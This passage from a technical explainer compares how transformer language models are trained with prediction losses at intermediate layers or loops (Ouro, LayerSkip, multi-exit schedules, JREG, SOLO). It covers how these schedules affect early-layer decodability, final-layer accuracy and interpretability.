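and the last loop receives whatever probability is left. If the gate gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 after the first three loops, for example, the four exit probabilities are 0.10, 0.27, 0.315 and 0.315. These probabilities are the weights. For each token, the training objective is

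Σₜ p(t) · CEₜ − β · H(p), where H(p) = −Σₜ p(t) log p(t).

The first part averages the losses of the separate loops rather than scoring a mixture of their predictions, so each loop has to predict the token on its own.

H is the entropy of the exit probabilities, which is largest when they are all equal. Subtracting it rewards the gate for spreading probability across the loops. Zhu and colleagues explain that without this term, the gate shifts probability to the later loops because they usually have lower losses. Those loops then receive more training and improve further, so the gate shifts more probability to them, until all of it is on the last loop. ELBERT's weights have the same tendency, but Xie and colleagues did not add a term to counter it.

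The size of β determines how far the weights can move apart. For a single token with fixed losses, the objective is lowest when

p(t) is proportional to exp(−CEₜ / β).

Suppose the losses after the four loops are 2.60, 2.50, 2.45 and 2.43. With β = 0.1, the best weights are about 0.07, 0.20, 0.33 and 0.40. With β = 0.05, they are about 0.02, 0.13, 0.34 and 0.51. The gate can only approximate these values, because it computes the weights from the hidden state, without access to the losses. Zhu and colleagues began with β = 0.1 and eight loops. After the loss became unstable, they reduced the number of loops to four, and in the later stages they used β = 0.05 so that the model could weight particular depths more heavily.

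The entropy term is equivalent to penalising the KL divergence between the exit probabilities and a uniform distribution, because the two differ only by a constant. Other methods use a distribution that favours early exits, but Zhu and colleagues chose a uniform one so that the exit point would depend on the input's difficulty rather than on a built-in preference for less computation.

In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues froze the language model and retrained only the gate. After each loop from the second onwards, the target for continuing was σ(50 · (I − 0.005)), where I is how much that loop lowered the loss relative to the previous one, or zero if it did not lower it. An improvement of 0.05 gives a target of 0.90. No improvement gives 0.44, although they describe the target as close to 0 when the model should stop. This stage cannot change how well the head decodes any loop's hidden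 states, because the head and the hidden states stay the same.

Later work casts doubt on whether the gate responds to difficulty. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) found that Ouro's tokens mostly exited after the second or third loop, depending on the stopping threshold, and never after the first. Most tokens also exited at about the same depth as their neighbours. The paper attributes this to the entropy term, which pushes each token's exit probabilities towards uniform independently of other tokens. If the four probabilities are equal, their running total is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so a threshold of 0.5 stops every token after the second loop, and 0.6 after the third.

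*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used the gate to choose how many loops each question should get, and compared this with assigning the same depths at random. On 50 held-out questions, the gate did better only once, by 0.88 to 0.861, which the author does not consider a robust gain. Zhu and colleagues had found that the gate beat a fixed depth on a standard knowledge test, but their gate chose a depth for each token rather than each question. Both later studies examined finished models, whose gates had been through the second stage, so they are only indirect evidence about the weights during pretraining. Still, they suggest that those weights may have been closer to a fixed rule than the objective required.

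### The rules side by side

The table gives the weights for a model with four layers, or four loops for ELBERT and Ouro, scaled to add up to 1 apart from rounding.

| Rule | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Linear | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| LayerSkip, e = 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| LayerSkip, e = 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
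| ELBERT, at the start of training | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Ouro, example losses, β = 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Ouro, example losses, β = 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

The last layer's share of the weight shrinks as models get deeper. With 32 layers, it is 3% under equal weights, 6% under linear weights, and under LayerSkip's formula 11% with e = 0.2 and 9% with e = 1. The scale e matters much less here than in the four-layer model because the extra L − 1 that the formula gives the last layer is small compared with the sum of so many quadratic terms. The rules still differ in how much weight they give the upper layers. The top eight layers receive 25% under equal weights, 43% under linear weights and 59% under LayerSkip's formula with e = 0.2.

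A 32-layer model trained on all these losses at every step would therefore receive most of its supervision from layers other than the last. This may be one reason several teams also vary the weights during training.

### Changing the weights during training

Al-Rfou and colleagues switched off the intermediate losses one by one, starting with the lowest layer. In a model with n layers, the loss at layer l stopped after a fraction l/(2n) of the training. With 64 layers, the first layer's loss stopped after less than 1% of the run and the 63rd layer's after 49%. Over 4 million steps, this schedule drops one loss every 31,250 steps. The paper gives the interval as 62,500, but at that rate the losses would have lasted for almost the whole run instead of half of it. The best version of the model came from around step 2.5 million, about half a million steps after the last intermediate loss had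 ended, so no intermediate loss was keeping the earlier layers readable by then.

LayerSkip's gradual curriculum, one of the two it uses, works in the opposite direction. It starts with the last layer's loss and adds the next layer down every T/(2L) steps, where T is the total number of training steps and L is the number of layers. All the losses are active by the middle of training and stay active. Elhoushi and colleagues used this curriculum to fine-tune a 24-layer model to turn spoken-style requests into structured commands. They wanted to use the intermediate predictions after training, whereas Al-Rfou and colleagues needed the intermediate losses only to get a deep network to train.

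The other curriculum is the rotation described in the previous section. R, the spacing between the supervised layers, was 8 for the 32-layer model mentioned there and 16 for another. In three other runs, R was one less than the number of layers, so no step needed more than two readings.

Rotation also changes the weights, because the formula normalises over only the layers active at each step. With 32 layers, R = 8 and e = 0.2, if the last layer's loss stays on throughout, its share at each step is between 42% and 59%, compared with 11% when all the losses are active. If the last layer takes its turn like the others, it receives 59% at one step in eight and nothing at the rest, or about 7% on average. The published formula makes no exception for the last layer. Anyone who reimplements the method has to choose between these two options, and the choice changes the average weight of the final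 prediction by a factor of about seven.

Jiang and colleagues trained their image models on the last layer's loss alone at odd-numbered steps and on the linearly weighted sum at even-numbered steps. They took the idea from an early-exit version of BERT, whose developers had reported that using only the weighted sum made the last layer worse. In a four-layer model, alternating would give average weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.70, much closer to LayerSkip's than to the linear rule's. In their 12-layer model, it raises the last layer's average share of the weight from 15% to 58%.

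A schedule from April 2026 supervises one randomly chosen layer at each step. It comes from Parameter Golf, an OpenAI contest in small-model training. As *Improving one small model* explains, every entrant uses the same data and eight H100 processors, trains for ten minutes, and must fit the final model into 16,000,000 bytes. The contestant channyzf6, in *Notable Non-Record*, submitted an 11-layer model with a loss of

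CE_L + α · CEₗ, with l drawn at random from three upper layers.

The shared output head decodes both layers. The weight α rises to 0.01 over the first 200 steps, stays there until 70% of the way through training, and falls to zero by 85%. Each of the three layers therefore has an average weight of about 0.003, far below any non-zero weight in the table above. The final model is a running average of the parameters from many training steps, and ending the extra loss early keeps its fluctuations out of that average.

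The entry scored 1.08288 bits per byte (lower is better), while the best entry at the time averaged 1.0810 over three runs. According to channyzf6, the extra loss made each step slightly more effective, but the time it took slightly outweighed the gain. By the formula V/12*d*, with a vocabulary of 8,192 and a width of 512, one extra reading takes about as much arithmetic as 1.3 layers. In the same training time, supervising one randomly chosen layer gave a better final score than supervising all three at every step. The published score comes from a single run and is only 0.0019 from the best entry's, so the entry is better evidence about how much time the extra loss takes than about its effect on prediction.

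### Controlled comparisons

Most of these methods differ in their models, data and stopping rules as well as in their weights, so their published results are not enough to rank the schedules. *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* (Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues, 2025) compared several schedules on the same networks, with a separate classifier at each exit, and measured accuracy at different computing budgets. At a 25% budget, inputs exit early often enough to use a quarter of the full network's computation on average. Training continued until no exit was still improving, so slower schedules had time to catch up.

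They mainly compared three approaches:

- Joint training uses all the losses from the start.
- Disjoint training first trains the network with only the last loss, then freezes it and trains the intermediate classifiers.
- Mixed training also begins with only the last loss, but then trains the network and all the classifiers together.

They also tried Jiang and colleagues' alternation and three approaches that add or train the exits one at a time. The results below are for a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes.

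| Schedule | Accuracy at 25% budget | Accuracy at 50% budget | Accuracy at 100% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | 28.3% | 47.3% | 64.0% |
| Joint | 40.9% | 60.5% | 66.5% |
| Mixed | 41.7% | 64.1% | 70.3% |
| Alternating | 37.9% | 59.1% | 68.4% |
| Mixed, adding exits from the top down | 40.6% | 64.8% | 71.6% |
| Adding exits from the bottom up | 42.7% | 51.5% | 54.4% |
| Training one section at a time from the bottom up | 32.4% | 33.5% | 34.5% |

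Starting at the bottom did badly at the full budget, especially when each new loss could change only its own section of the network. Starting at the top, as LayerSkip's gradual curriculum does, did best. This advantage did not carry over to a BERT model that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. There, adding exits from the top down reached 81.4% at the full budget, compared with 85.3% for ordinary mixed training and 84.4% for joint training. Kubaty and colleagues write that alternation consistently did worse than joint training, but in their results for this vision transformer and two other image networks, it was worse at low budgets and slightly better at the full one. Extra steps on the last loss should produce this pattern.

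On the much larger ImageNet dataset, the same kind of vision transformer reached 71.6% accuracy at the full budget with disjoint training, 68.4% with joint training and 71.2% with mixed training. At the 25% budget, the figures were 10.2%, 36.4% and 35.9%. Mixed training therefore kept nearly all of joint training's benefit for early exits and lost little accuracy at the full budget. It did less well when the researchers adapted a larger vision transformer, which others had trained on ImageNet, to CIFAR-100. At the full budget, disjoint training reached 90.0%, mixed training 88.2% and joint training 87.9%.

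Kubaty and colleagues explain the difference by measuring how closely each classifier's gradient aligns with the total gradient. The middle classifiers' gradients align best in joint training, while the last classifier's aligns best in mixed training. In one experiment, joint training took 1,610 epochs (passes through the data) on average, mixed training took 1,166, and disjoint training took 523.

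They tested the weights themselves with a 50-layer image network on Tiny ImageNet. The numbers are percentage-point changes in accuracy compared with the same training without the adjustment.

| Adjustment | Joint, lowest budget | Joint, full budget | Mixed, lowest budget | Mixed, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights rise with depth | −1.7 | +1.06 | −1.08 | +0.25 |
| Weights fall with depth | +0.6 | 0.0 | +0.69 | −0.46 |
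| Weighting from Shallow-Deep Networks, an earlier method | −3.75 | +0.94 | −3.39 | +0.23 |
| Rescaled gradients instead of losses | +0.31 | +0.71 | −1.16 | −0.02 |

Weights that rise with depth made the final answer more accurate and the earliest exits less accurate, as the reasoning behind the linear rule predicts. The gains at the full budget are small, given that the joint baseline's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.75 points over three runs, and they nearly vanish in mixed training. In this experiment, the choice between joint and mixed training mattered more than the choice of weights, because mixed training without any adjustment was 2.2 points better than joint training at the full budget.

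Leaving some layers out had a similar effect. Joint training reached 65.6% at the full budget with a classifier at every block of the network, and 67.2% with one at every third block. With the wider spacing, mixed training fell from 67.4% to 66.7%. Wider spacing would also be a drawback for someone who wants to read every layer, given how poorly the output head decoded the unsupervised layers in Zhang and colleagues' models.

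These results may not fully apply to a language model with a shared output head. A shared head may create more conflict between the losses, because it cannot adapt to each layer as separate classifiers can. The tasks also had at most 1,000 classes, while language models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens. The evidence for large language models is mostly Elhoushi and colleagues' observation that supervising every layer at every step harmed the last layer.

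### What the schedules were chosen for

Xie, Schuster, Elhoushi and their colleagues wanted faster inference, and judged their loss weights by how accurate the model remained when it stopped early. Zhu and colleagues had the related aim of using more computation on hard tokens than on easy ones. Al-Rfou and colleagues wanted a very deep network to train well, and channyzf6 wanted the best prediction after ten minutes. Kubaty and colleagues compared schedules by accuracy and the amount of computation used.

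Jiang and colleagues came closest to making interpretation a goal. They wanted to know how representations develop from layer to layer, and used the accuracy of each layer to find the smallest depth that a task needs. But they chose linear weights over equal ones because the last layer was more accurate with them. None of these teams chose a schedule because it made the model easier to interpret, or compared schedules by what a researcher could learn from the readouts.

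Such a comparison might lead to different choices. The equal weights that Jiang and colleagues rejected gave better predictions in the shallow layers. LayerSkip's zero weight for the first layer does little harm if nobody intends to stop there, but it means that layer isn't directly trained to be decoded, which matters to anyone who wants to follow a prediction from the beginning. Switching off the intermediate losses before the end of training can help the final model, but later training can then move the hidden states away from the directions that the output head uses.

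## What this training does to early layers and to the final answer

The most complete results for large language models come from LayerSkip, a 2024 method that lets a model stop at an intermediate layer. Elhoushi and colleagues further trained pretrained Llama models with prediction losses at intermediate layers. After this training, the output head could predict the next token fairly well from middle layers that it could barely decode before. The last layer predicted ordinary text about as well as before but was less accurate on test questions, especially in the newer Llama 3 models.

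### Llama before and after LayerSkip

LayerSkip combines these losses with layer dropout, which skips layers at random during training so that the model relies less on its later layers. The update at layer l becomes

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + m · Fₗ,

where m is 0 with probability pₗ and 1 otherwise. The probability rises from zero at the first layer to a maximum, usually 0.1, at the last. In a 32-layer model with that maximum, training skips layer 16 about 4% of the time.

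The Llama 2 models received 52 billion extra tokens and Llama 3 8B received 419 billion. The table compares each model before and after this training. MMLU tests academic knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Middle-layer perplexity on Wikipedia | Last-layer perplexity on Wikipedia | Middle-layer MMLU | Last-layer MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1,900 → 8.12 | 4.32 → 4.30 | 38.9 → 40.2 | 46.0 → 43.1 |
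| Llama 2 13B | 507 → 10.5 | 3.97 → 3.98 | 49.2 → 52.9 | 55.2 → 53.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 110,000 → 12.2 | 5.63 → 5.38 | 27.6 → 38.1 | 66.5 → 60.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 218,000 → 22.1 | 8.52 → 8.38 | 25.8 → 25.9 | 31.2 → 24.8 |

One divided by the perplexity is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the readout assigns to the correct token. The extra training raised this from 0.05% to 12% at the middle layer of Llama 2 7B, compared with 23% at the last layer. Guessing uniformly over Llama 3's vocabulary would give a perplexity of 128,256. The middle layer of the original Llama 3 8B did barely better than that on Wikipedia. On computer code it did much worse, with a perplexity of 295,000, because the head gave high probabilities to wrong tokens. The extra training reduced its perplexity on code to 3.75.

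A layer can score well on multiple-choice questions even if the output head decodes it poorly. The original Llama 2 13B answered 49.2% of MMLU questions correctly from its middle layer, despite a perplexity of 507. It only had to rank four options, whereas perplexity depends on the probabilities of all 32,000 tokens. Open-ended questions are harder because the answer can be any text and one wrong token can spoil the rest. On the factual questions in NaturalQuestions, training raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B's middle layer from 0.06% to 4.07%, still far below the original model's 25.1% at full depth.

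Earlier layers still produced poor text on their own. When LayerSkip's Llama 2 7B stopped at layer 8 of 32, its news summaries scored 0.012 on ROUGE-2, which measures how many word pairs a summary shares with a reference, compared with 0.079 for the full model. But when layer 8 drafted up to 12 tokens at a time for the full model to check, the full model accepted 68.9% of them. Most of the individual predictions were therefore right, so the poor summaries probably came from errors that built up without correction.

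Other researchers found a similar limit. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) describes a T5-large model trained to summarise conversations with a weighted loss at every decoder layer. Summaries from its earliest layers still had almost no overlap with the reference summaries, so later experiments did not allow exits from the first four layers. *GREEN-CODE* (2025) fine-tuned code models with intermediate losses through a single head and also allowed no exit before layer 4.

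### Exit losses or layer dropout

Layer dropout might make early layers easier to decode even without the extra losses. When training skips a layer, the next one receives a state that the skipped layer has not changed, which should encourage neighbouring layers to use the same directions. With a maximum dropout rate of 0.1, the output head also receives the second-to-last layer's state about one time in ten. But it almost never receives a middle layer's state directly, because training would have to skip every later layer at once.

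Elhoushi and colleagues compared dropout and the exit losses by pretraining a 24-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, and they varied the batch size to train on about 26, 52 or 105 billion tokens. They measured perplexity on held-out code. In ordinary training, more tokens lowered the last layer's perplexity but drastically raised layer 12's. The exit losses prevented this rise, whereas dropout only reduced it. The runs with dropout also used twice the learning rate, so the comparison does not fully isolate dropout's effect, but it shows that the exit losses mattered more for readability.

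Using the two together gave much better results at earlier layers on one of two programming tests when the original 7-billion-parameter Llama was fine-tuned on code.

### What the last layer lost

After LayerSkip training, the last layer's MMLU score was 1.5 to 2.9 points lower in the Llama 2 models and about 6 points lower in the Llama 3 models. The smallest model scored at chance level. Llama 3 8B fell from 54.2% to 45.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, although its Wikipedia perplexity improved slightly. A model can therefore become worse at answering difficult questions even when it predicts text better on average.

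However, the extra losses may not have caused all of this decline. The original models used for comparison were not trained on the extra tokens, and training on a new mixture of text can change test scores by itself. Llama 3 8B was trained on eight times as many extra tokens as the Llama 2 models, so its larger decline could be partly due to the data.

Three other LayerSkip experiments used baselines trained on the same data:

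- **Pretraining from scratch.** Models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters each saw 26 billion tokens. Compared with ordinary training, the last layer was slightly worse on some tests and better on others.
- **Fine-tuning on code.** The last layer of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama was almost as accurate as after ordinary fine-tuning on the same 5.2 billion tokens.
- **Fine-tuning on commands.** When the 24-layer model learned to turn requests into commands, its last layer produced about 3% fewer exact matches than after ordinary fine-tuning. Layer 12 reached 77%, whereas the ordinary model produced no exact matches once layers were removed.

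The fine-tuning on commands gives the clearest evidence that this training can make the final answer worse, although dropout may have contributed, and the experiment gave the early losses the largest weight the method allows. The pretraining comparison is reassuring, but it used only 26 billion tokens, about 1% of what Llama 2 was trained on, and some of the models' scores were close to chance.

### Why longer-trained models may suffer more

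Elhoushi and colleagues suggest that LayerSkip harmed Llama 3 more than Llama 2 because Llama 3's middle layers were already harder to read. They describe these layers' perplexities as two or three orders of magnitude higher than Llama 2's. In their results, Llama 3 8B's perplexities are about 60 times Llama 2 7B's on Wikipedia and books, and about 300 times on code. Llama 3's vocabulary, which is four times as large, would account for a small part of the difference. They attribute most of it to longer pretraining, because the middle layers of their 1.5-billion-parameter models also became harder to read as the models saw more tokens. Making such layers readable requires a larger change to the model, which may do more damage to the last layer. They therefore suggest using the method from the start of pretraining, but they did not test this over a run as long as Llama 3's.

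Later research supports the idea that training makes the last layers more distinctive. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, measured how far each layer turns the hidden state:

Ψₗ = (1 − cos(hₗ₋₁, hₗ)) / 2.

Ψ is 0 if the direction stays the same and 1 if it reverses. The jump rate for the last layer is 100 times the amount by which its Ψ exceeds the previous layer's, or zero if its Ψ is not larger. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the jump rate rose from 1.1 a fifth of the way through pretraining to 10.0 at the end.

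The number of training steps matters too. When Shibata and colleagues trained a 170-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, its jump rate was 1.93 with the training divided into 20,000 steps and 7.24 with 200,000 smaller steps. Elhoushi and colleagues, who used a different measure, had kept the number of steps fixed and varied the number of tokens. Together, the experiments suggest that more text and more updates can each move the earlier layers away from the form the output head decodes.

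However, newer models are not always harder to read early. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) estimated how much computation several models could skip if a perfect rule chose when to stop. With an accuracy loss of at most 5% on MMLU, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.69% of its layers, Llama 3 8B only 0.18% and Qwen3 8B 0.10%. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which is newer than Llama 3, could skip 7.26%. Wei and colleagues conclude that continued pretraining and later tuning tend to make early exit less useful, but that size and architecture also matter.

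### Aligned training

Jiang and colleagues call their version of deep supervision aligned training. Unlike LayerSkip, it does not use layer dropout.

Aligned training reduced the effective depth of a 12-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, from 12 to about 7. Effective depth is the first layer whose accuracy reaches a chosen level. Ordinary classifiers with 6, 9 and 12 layers all kept improving up to their last layer, so each had spread the task across all its layers. When the aligned model was cut off after 6 or 9 layers, it was slightly more accurate than an ordinary model with the same number of layers.

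The hidden states of the aligned models were also closer in direction to the last layer's, and their top prediction reached its final value at an earlier layer, a point the researchers call saturation. When images could exit once the model's confidence passed a threshold, most images in the larger ImageNet dataset left the aligned model at an early layer, while most went through every layer of the ordinary model. The ordinary model was 80.28% accurate, 2.3 points better than the aligned model with early exits. That difference includes the accuracy lost by stopping early, so it does not measure how much accuracy the last layer lost.

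Aligned fine-tuning improved BERT's accuracy at every layer on several language-understanding tests. It also made GPT-2's intermediate layers better at predicting Wikipedia text, and the passages generated from them were more coherent and varied. Both are 12-layer models fine-tuned on fairly small datasets, so the results may not hold for Llama 3. Deep supervision can also help the final answer. Jiang and colleagues point to DETR, an object-detection transformer that becomes much less accurate without its intermediate losses.

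They also offer a theory of why predictions should improve steadily with depth. If a hidden state moves in a straight line towards its final value, its direction gets closer to the final one at every layer. If the rows of the output head are also arranged so that all classes are equally far apart, the correct class's probability must rise at every layer. That arrangement needs K − 1 dimensions for K classes, but GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and only 768 dimensions, so the theory cannot hold exactly for GPT-2. Real predictions also do not always improve steadily. On one prompt, Elhoushi and colleagues saw the original Llama predict the correct token, "range", at layer 7, switch to other tokens between layers 22 and 26, and then return to "range".

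### Smoothing the last layers without decoding them

Deep supervision makes early layers predict the text and also brings their directions closer to the last layer's. The jump-suppressing regulariser, JREG, targets only changes of direction. Shibata and colleagues add a weighted sum of the turns Ψₗ to the ordinary loss:

total loss = CE_L + λ Σₗ wₗΨₗ.

Here CE_L is the last layer's cross-entropy and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the main settings, 63% of the weight falls on the last layer and 23% on the one before. Penalising only the last layer moved the jump to the second-to-last layer instead of removing it. The method does not use the output head at intermediate layers, so it avoids the computation of extra readouts. Training took about as long as usual but used 9–36% more memory.

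The researchers pretrained models with 170 million, 1 billion and 3.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The jump rate fell to zero at every size. In the largest model, the last layer's average turn fell from the equivalent of about 32 degrees to 5, and most earlier layers turned the state more than before. From the smallest model to the largest, average accuracy on nine tests rose from 47.5% to 48.5%, from 55.8% to 56.2% and from 60.2% to 60.8%. But across ten random seeds, the smallest model gained only 0.41 points on average, and ordinary training did better in three of the ten pairs.

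The last layers can therefore become much smoother without harming the final answer. This suggests that LayerSkip's harm to the final answer may come from making early layers predict the text rather than from bringing the layers' directions closer together. But the comparison is only suggestive, because LayerSkip retrained finished models, whereas JREG was used from the start of pretraining.

Smoothness alone probably does not make middle layers readable. Jiang and colleagues tried a related penalty on the angle between each layer's state and the final layer's state. On ImageNet, it improved the intermediate layers' accuracy only slightly, while aligned training improved it a lot. They suspect that states can point in similar directions without separating the classes well.

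Early layers can also be readable when the change between layers isn't smooth. Shibata and colleagues found that a LayerSkip Llama model with 8 billion parameters still had a pronounced jump at its last layer. Earlier layers can give good predictions despite a large jump, since part of it can happen in directions that the head ignores.

### Training without gradients from later layers

Moon and colleagues used local training, which stops the gradient between blocks of layers. This method shows how good the final answer can be when each block learns only from its own prediction.

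Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *SOLO*. They pretrained 24-layer models with up to 2 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens, dividing each model into two or four blocks. Every block except the last had a small auxiliary head made of two transformer layers, followed by a read-only copy of the model's unembedding matrix. Only the final prediction loss could change the matrix, so later blocks could influence earlier ones through the matrix but not through gradients.

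| Parameters | Ordinary training | Two blocks | Four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | 28.04 (41.5%) | 29.05 (41.5%) | 31.19 (41.0%) |
| 1.3 billion | 21.61 (45.9%) | 22.29 (45.4%) | 23.59 (45.0%) |
| 2 billion | 20.93 (46.1%) | 21.57 (45.8%) | 22.21 (45.3%) |

The first figure is perplexity on Wikipedia text, and the percentage is average accuracy on six tests, both at the last layer. With four blocks, perplexity was 11% higher in the smallest model and 6% higher in the largest than with ordinary training. Moon and colleagues, who gave each block its own head, also found that more blocks made the result worse. In their 400-million-parameter model, the extra cross-entropy was 0.03 to 0.04 with two blocks, less than half the amount with four.

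These gaps suggest that blocks trained mainly to predict the next token can still build a good final answer together. They don't measure the effect of deep supervision, which normally also trains each layer with gradients from later layers. Gradients still flowed among the 6 or 12 layers inside each SOLO block, so the result may not extend to training every layer in isolation. The comparison also doesn't count the 11–13% of extra computation that the auxiliary heads added with two blocks.

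SOLO provides unusually direct evidence that a shared head matters. At 1.3 billion parameters and two blocks, giving the first block its own unembedding matrix raised perplexity from 22.29 to 22.73 and lowered average accuracy from 45.4% to 43.8%. In a much smaller model, Yin and colleagues took a trained unembedding matrix and rotated it differently for each block. Every block could still produce the same predictions, but the final perplexity was up to 13.3 higher than with SOLO, apparently because the later blocks had to use some of their capacity to translate between coordinates.

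Sharing gave no consistent benefit in image classifiers. When these had fewer classes than dimensions, a random matrix worked almost as well as a trained one, but in language models a random matrix raised perplexity by up to 33%. This difference is another reason not to assume that results from image classifiers apply to language models.

The SOLO exits predicted the same token as the final layer 71–75% of the time, compared with 16–51% for the intermediate layers of an ordinary model. The comparison favours SOLO because its exits include two extra transformer layers before the shared matrix.

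### Decodability without a known mechanism

A fall in a middle layer's perplexity shows that the output head can decode a better prediction from that layer, but it doesn't show whether the layer contains new information or only encodes the same information differently. In *AdaDecode* (2025), the original head gave low probabilities to the model's own output tokens when applied to the middle layers of a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Small new heads, trained while the rest of the model stayed frozen, predicted many of the same tokens confidently. Much of the information was already in those layers, so some of LayerSkip's large improvement on Llama 3 probably came from encoding it in a form that the head could decode.

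Which states the output head can decode depends closely on which predictions the training loss scores. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) compares two kinds of looped model. The first was trained with a loss on a prediction made from a mixture of the states after different passes. Its predictions became worse by about 0.2 bits per byte when the final layers received only the last state instead of the mixture. The same change made no difference to the second kind, which was trained with a loss that scored every pass separately.

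You also can't tell from perplexity how a model uses a readable state. In the earlier two-layer example, the first state was (1, 0), the final state was (2, 0), and the head decoded both as A. Three different second layers could produce that final state from the first, and the loss at each layer would be the same for all three. But they would respond differently if a researcher changed the first state to (0, 1), which the head decodes as B.

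| What the second layer does | Final state normally | Final state after the change | Final prediction after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | A and B tie |
| Doubles the first state | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | B |
| Replaces the first state with information from an earlier token | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | A |

In the last case, the first layer's prediction is perfectly readable but has no effect on the answer.

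A block can also reach a low training loss through a shortcut. Moon and colleagues trained a block to pick out its own future hidden states from among others in the same text. Its loss fell to about 0.28, compared with 8.3 for guessing, but the full model's next-token loss stalled at about 7.25 instead of reaching 2.9. The block had solved the task by encoding each token's position, without learning anything about the text's content.

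## The case that layers trained to be decodable are easier to interpret

The main reason to expect deep supervision to help with interpretability is that when the output head can decode every layer, a researcher can follow a prediction through the model in words instead of vectors. Different researchers have argued for different parts of this case, and some of them work with models that differ from the ones described so far, which are trained layer by layer.

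### A common vocabulary

In an ordinary model, the logit lens's output can change from one layer to the next because the prediction has changed or only because its encoding has. Training every layer through the same output head makes the second case less likely, because it pushes the layers towards encoding predictions in common directions.

SOLO provides some evidence for such a common vocabulary. It trained blocks of layers separately but read them all through one unembedding matrix. Yin and colleagues report that each deeper readout refined the previous prediction instead of replacing it. In a four-block model with 1.3 billion parameters, the readout after the first block reached a perplexity of 28.20 on Wikipedia text, about the same as a complete ordinary model with 340 million parameters (28.04).

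They also trained new models with a frozen matrix taken from a trained model. A matrix from a SOLO model made the blocks' states directly decodable, but a matrix from an ordinary model did not. Sharing a matrix may therefore not be enough, and the matrix apparently has to be trained alongside layers that use it for their own predictions.

### What each layer changes

With a common vocabulary, a researcher can describe a layer by the change it makes to the prediction. Leaving normalisation aside, layer l changes the score of token i by

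zᵢ(after l) − zᵢ(before l) = uᵢ · Fₗ,

where uᵢ is the token's row of U and Fₗ is the layer's update. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this direct logit attribution and notes that, in factual recall, a single layer often provides most of the boost to the correct token. A real head rescales each state before reading it, so the changes add up exactly only if the researcher holds that scale fixed.

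The arithmetic works in any transformer, but ordinary training only requires the final total to give a good prediction. One layer's update may look meaningless because a later layer will transform or cancel it. Deep supervision trains the running total at every layer to give a good prediction, so each update is also a correction to a prediction the model has learned to make.

Suppose a deeply supervised model with four layers has to complete the earlier prompt, "The capital of the country that contains Mount Fuji is", and the head decodes these made-up probabilities:

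| Layer | "the" | "Kyoto" | "Tokyo" | All other tokens | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 4.61 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Lincroft and colleagues suggest treating each readout as what the model would output if it had to stop at that layer. At layer 1, the output would be "the". At layer 2, it would be "Kyoto", and the two Japanese cities together have 60% of the probability. A reader can infer that the state now contains something that connects the sentence with Japan, even though the word "Japan" does not appear. "Tokyo" is the top prediction from layer 3 onward, so a model that stopped at layer 3 would already give the right answer.

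The reader can also compare what the layers contribute. Layer 2 lowers the cross-entropy the most, from 4.61 to 1.39. The choice between the two cities depends on the difference between their scores, which equals ln(p(Tokyo) / p(Kyoto)) because the softmax total cancels out. This difference is about −0.3 after layer 2, 1.1 after layer 3 and 3.4 after layer 4. Layer 3 moves Tokyo ahead of Kyoto, but layer 4 raises the difference by more (2.3, compared with 1.4).

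The readouts do not show how layer 3 came to favour "Tokyo". The layer may have retrieved the capital of Japan, or attention may have copied useful information from an earlier position. A reader also couldn't have predicted from the first two layers that "Kyoto" would lose its lead.

### How early the answer settles

The layer at which the answer appears and stays has a precise definition. If aₗ is the most probable token at layer l, the decision layer is the smallest l for which

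aₗ = aₗ₊₁ = … = a_L,

where L is the last layer. In the example, it is layer 3. This is the saturation point mentioned earlier. A researcher can identify the decision layer only after the whole model has run, because any later layer might still change the top token. The definition also compares each layer with the model's final answer, not with the correct one, so a model can settle early on a mistake.

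Jiang and colleagues go further and argue that effective depth, which depends on accuracy over a whole dataset, shows how many layers a task needs. Finding this number with ordinary training would mean training several models of different depths, but with their aligned training a researcher only has to apply the head at each layer of one model. They found a larger effective depth for ImageNet than for the easier CIFAR-10.

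This argument is stronger for a deeply supervised model than for an ordinary one. Ordinary training does not reward early answers, so an answer may appear at a later layer than necessary. Even with deep supervision, effective depth is only an upper bound on the number of layers needed. If the head decodes the right answers at layer 7, seven layers are enough, but another model might need fewer.

### Reading without a separate probe

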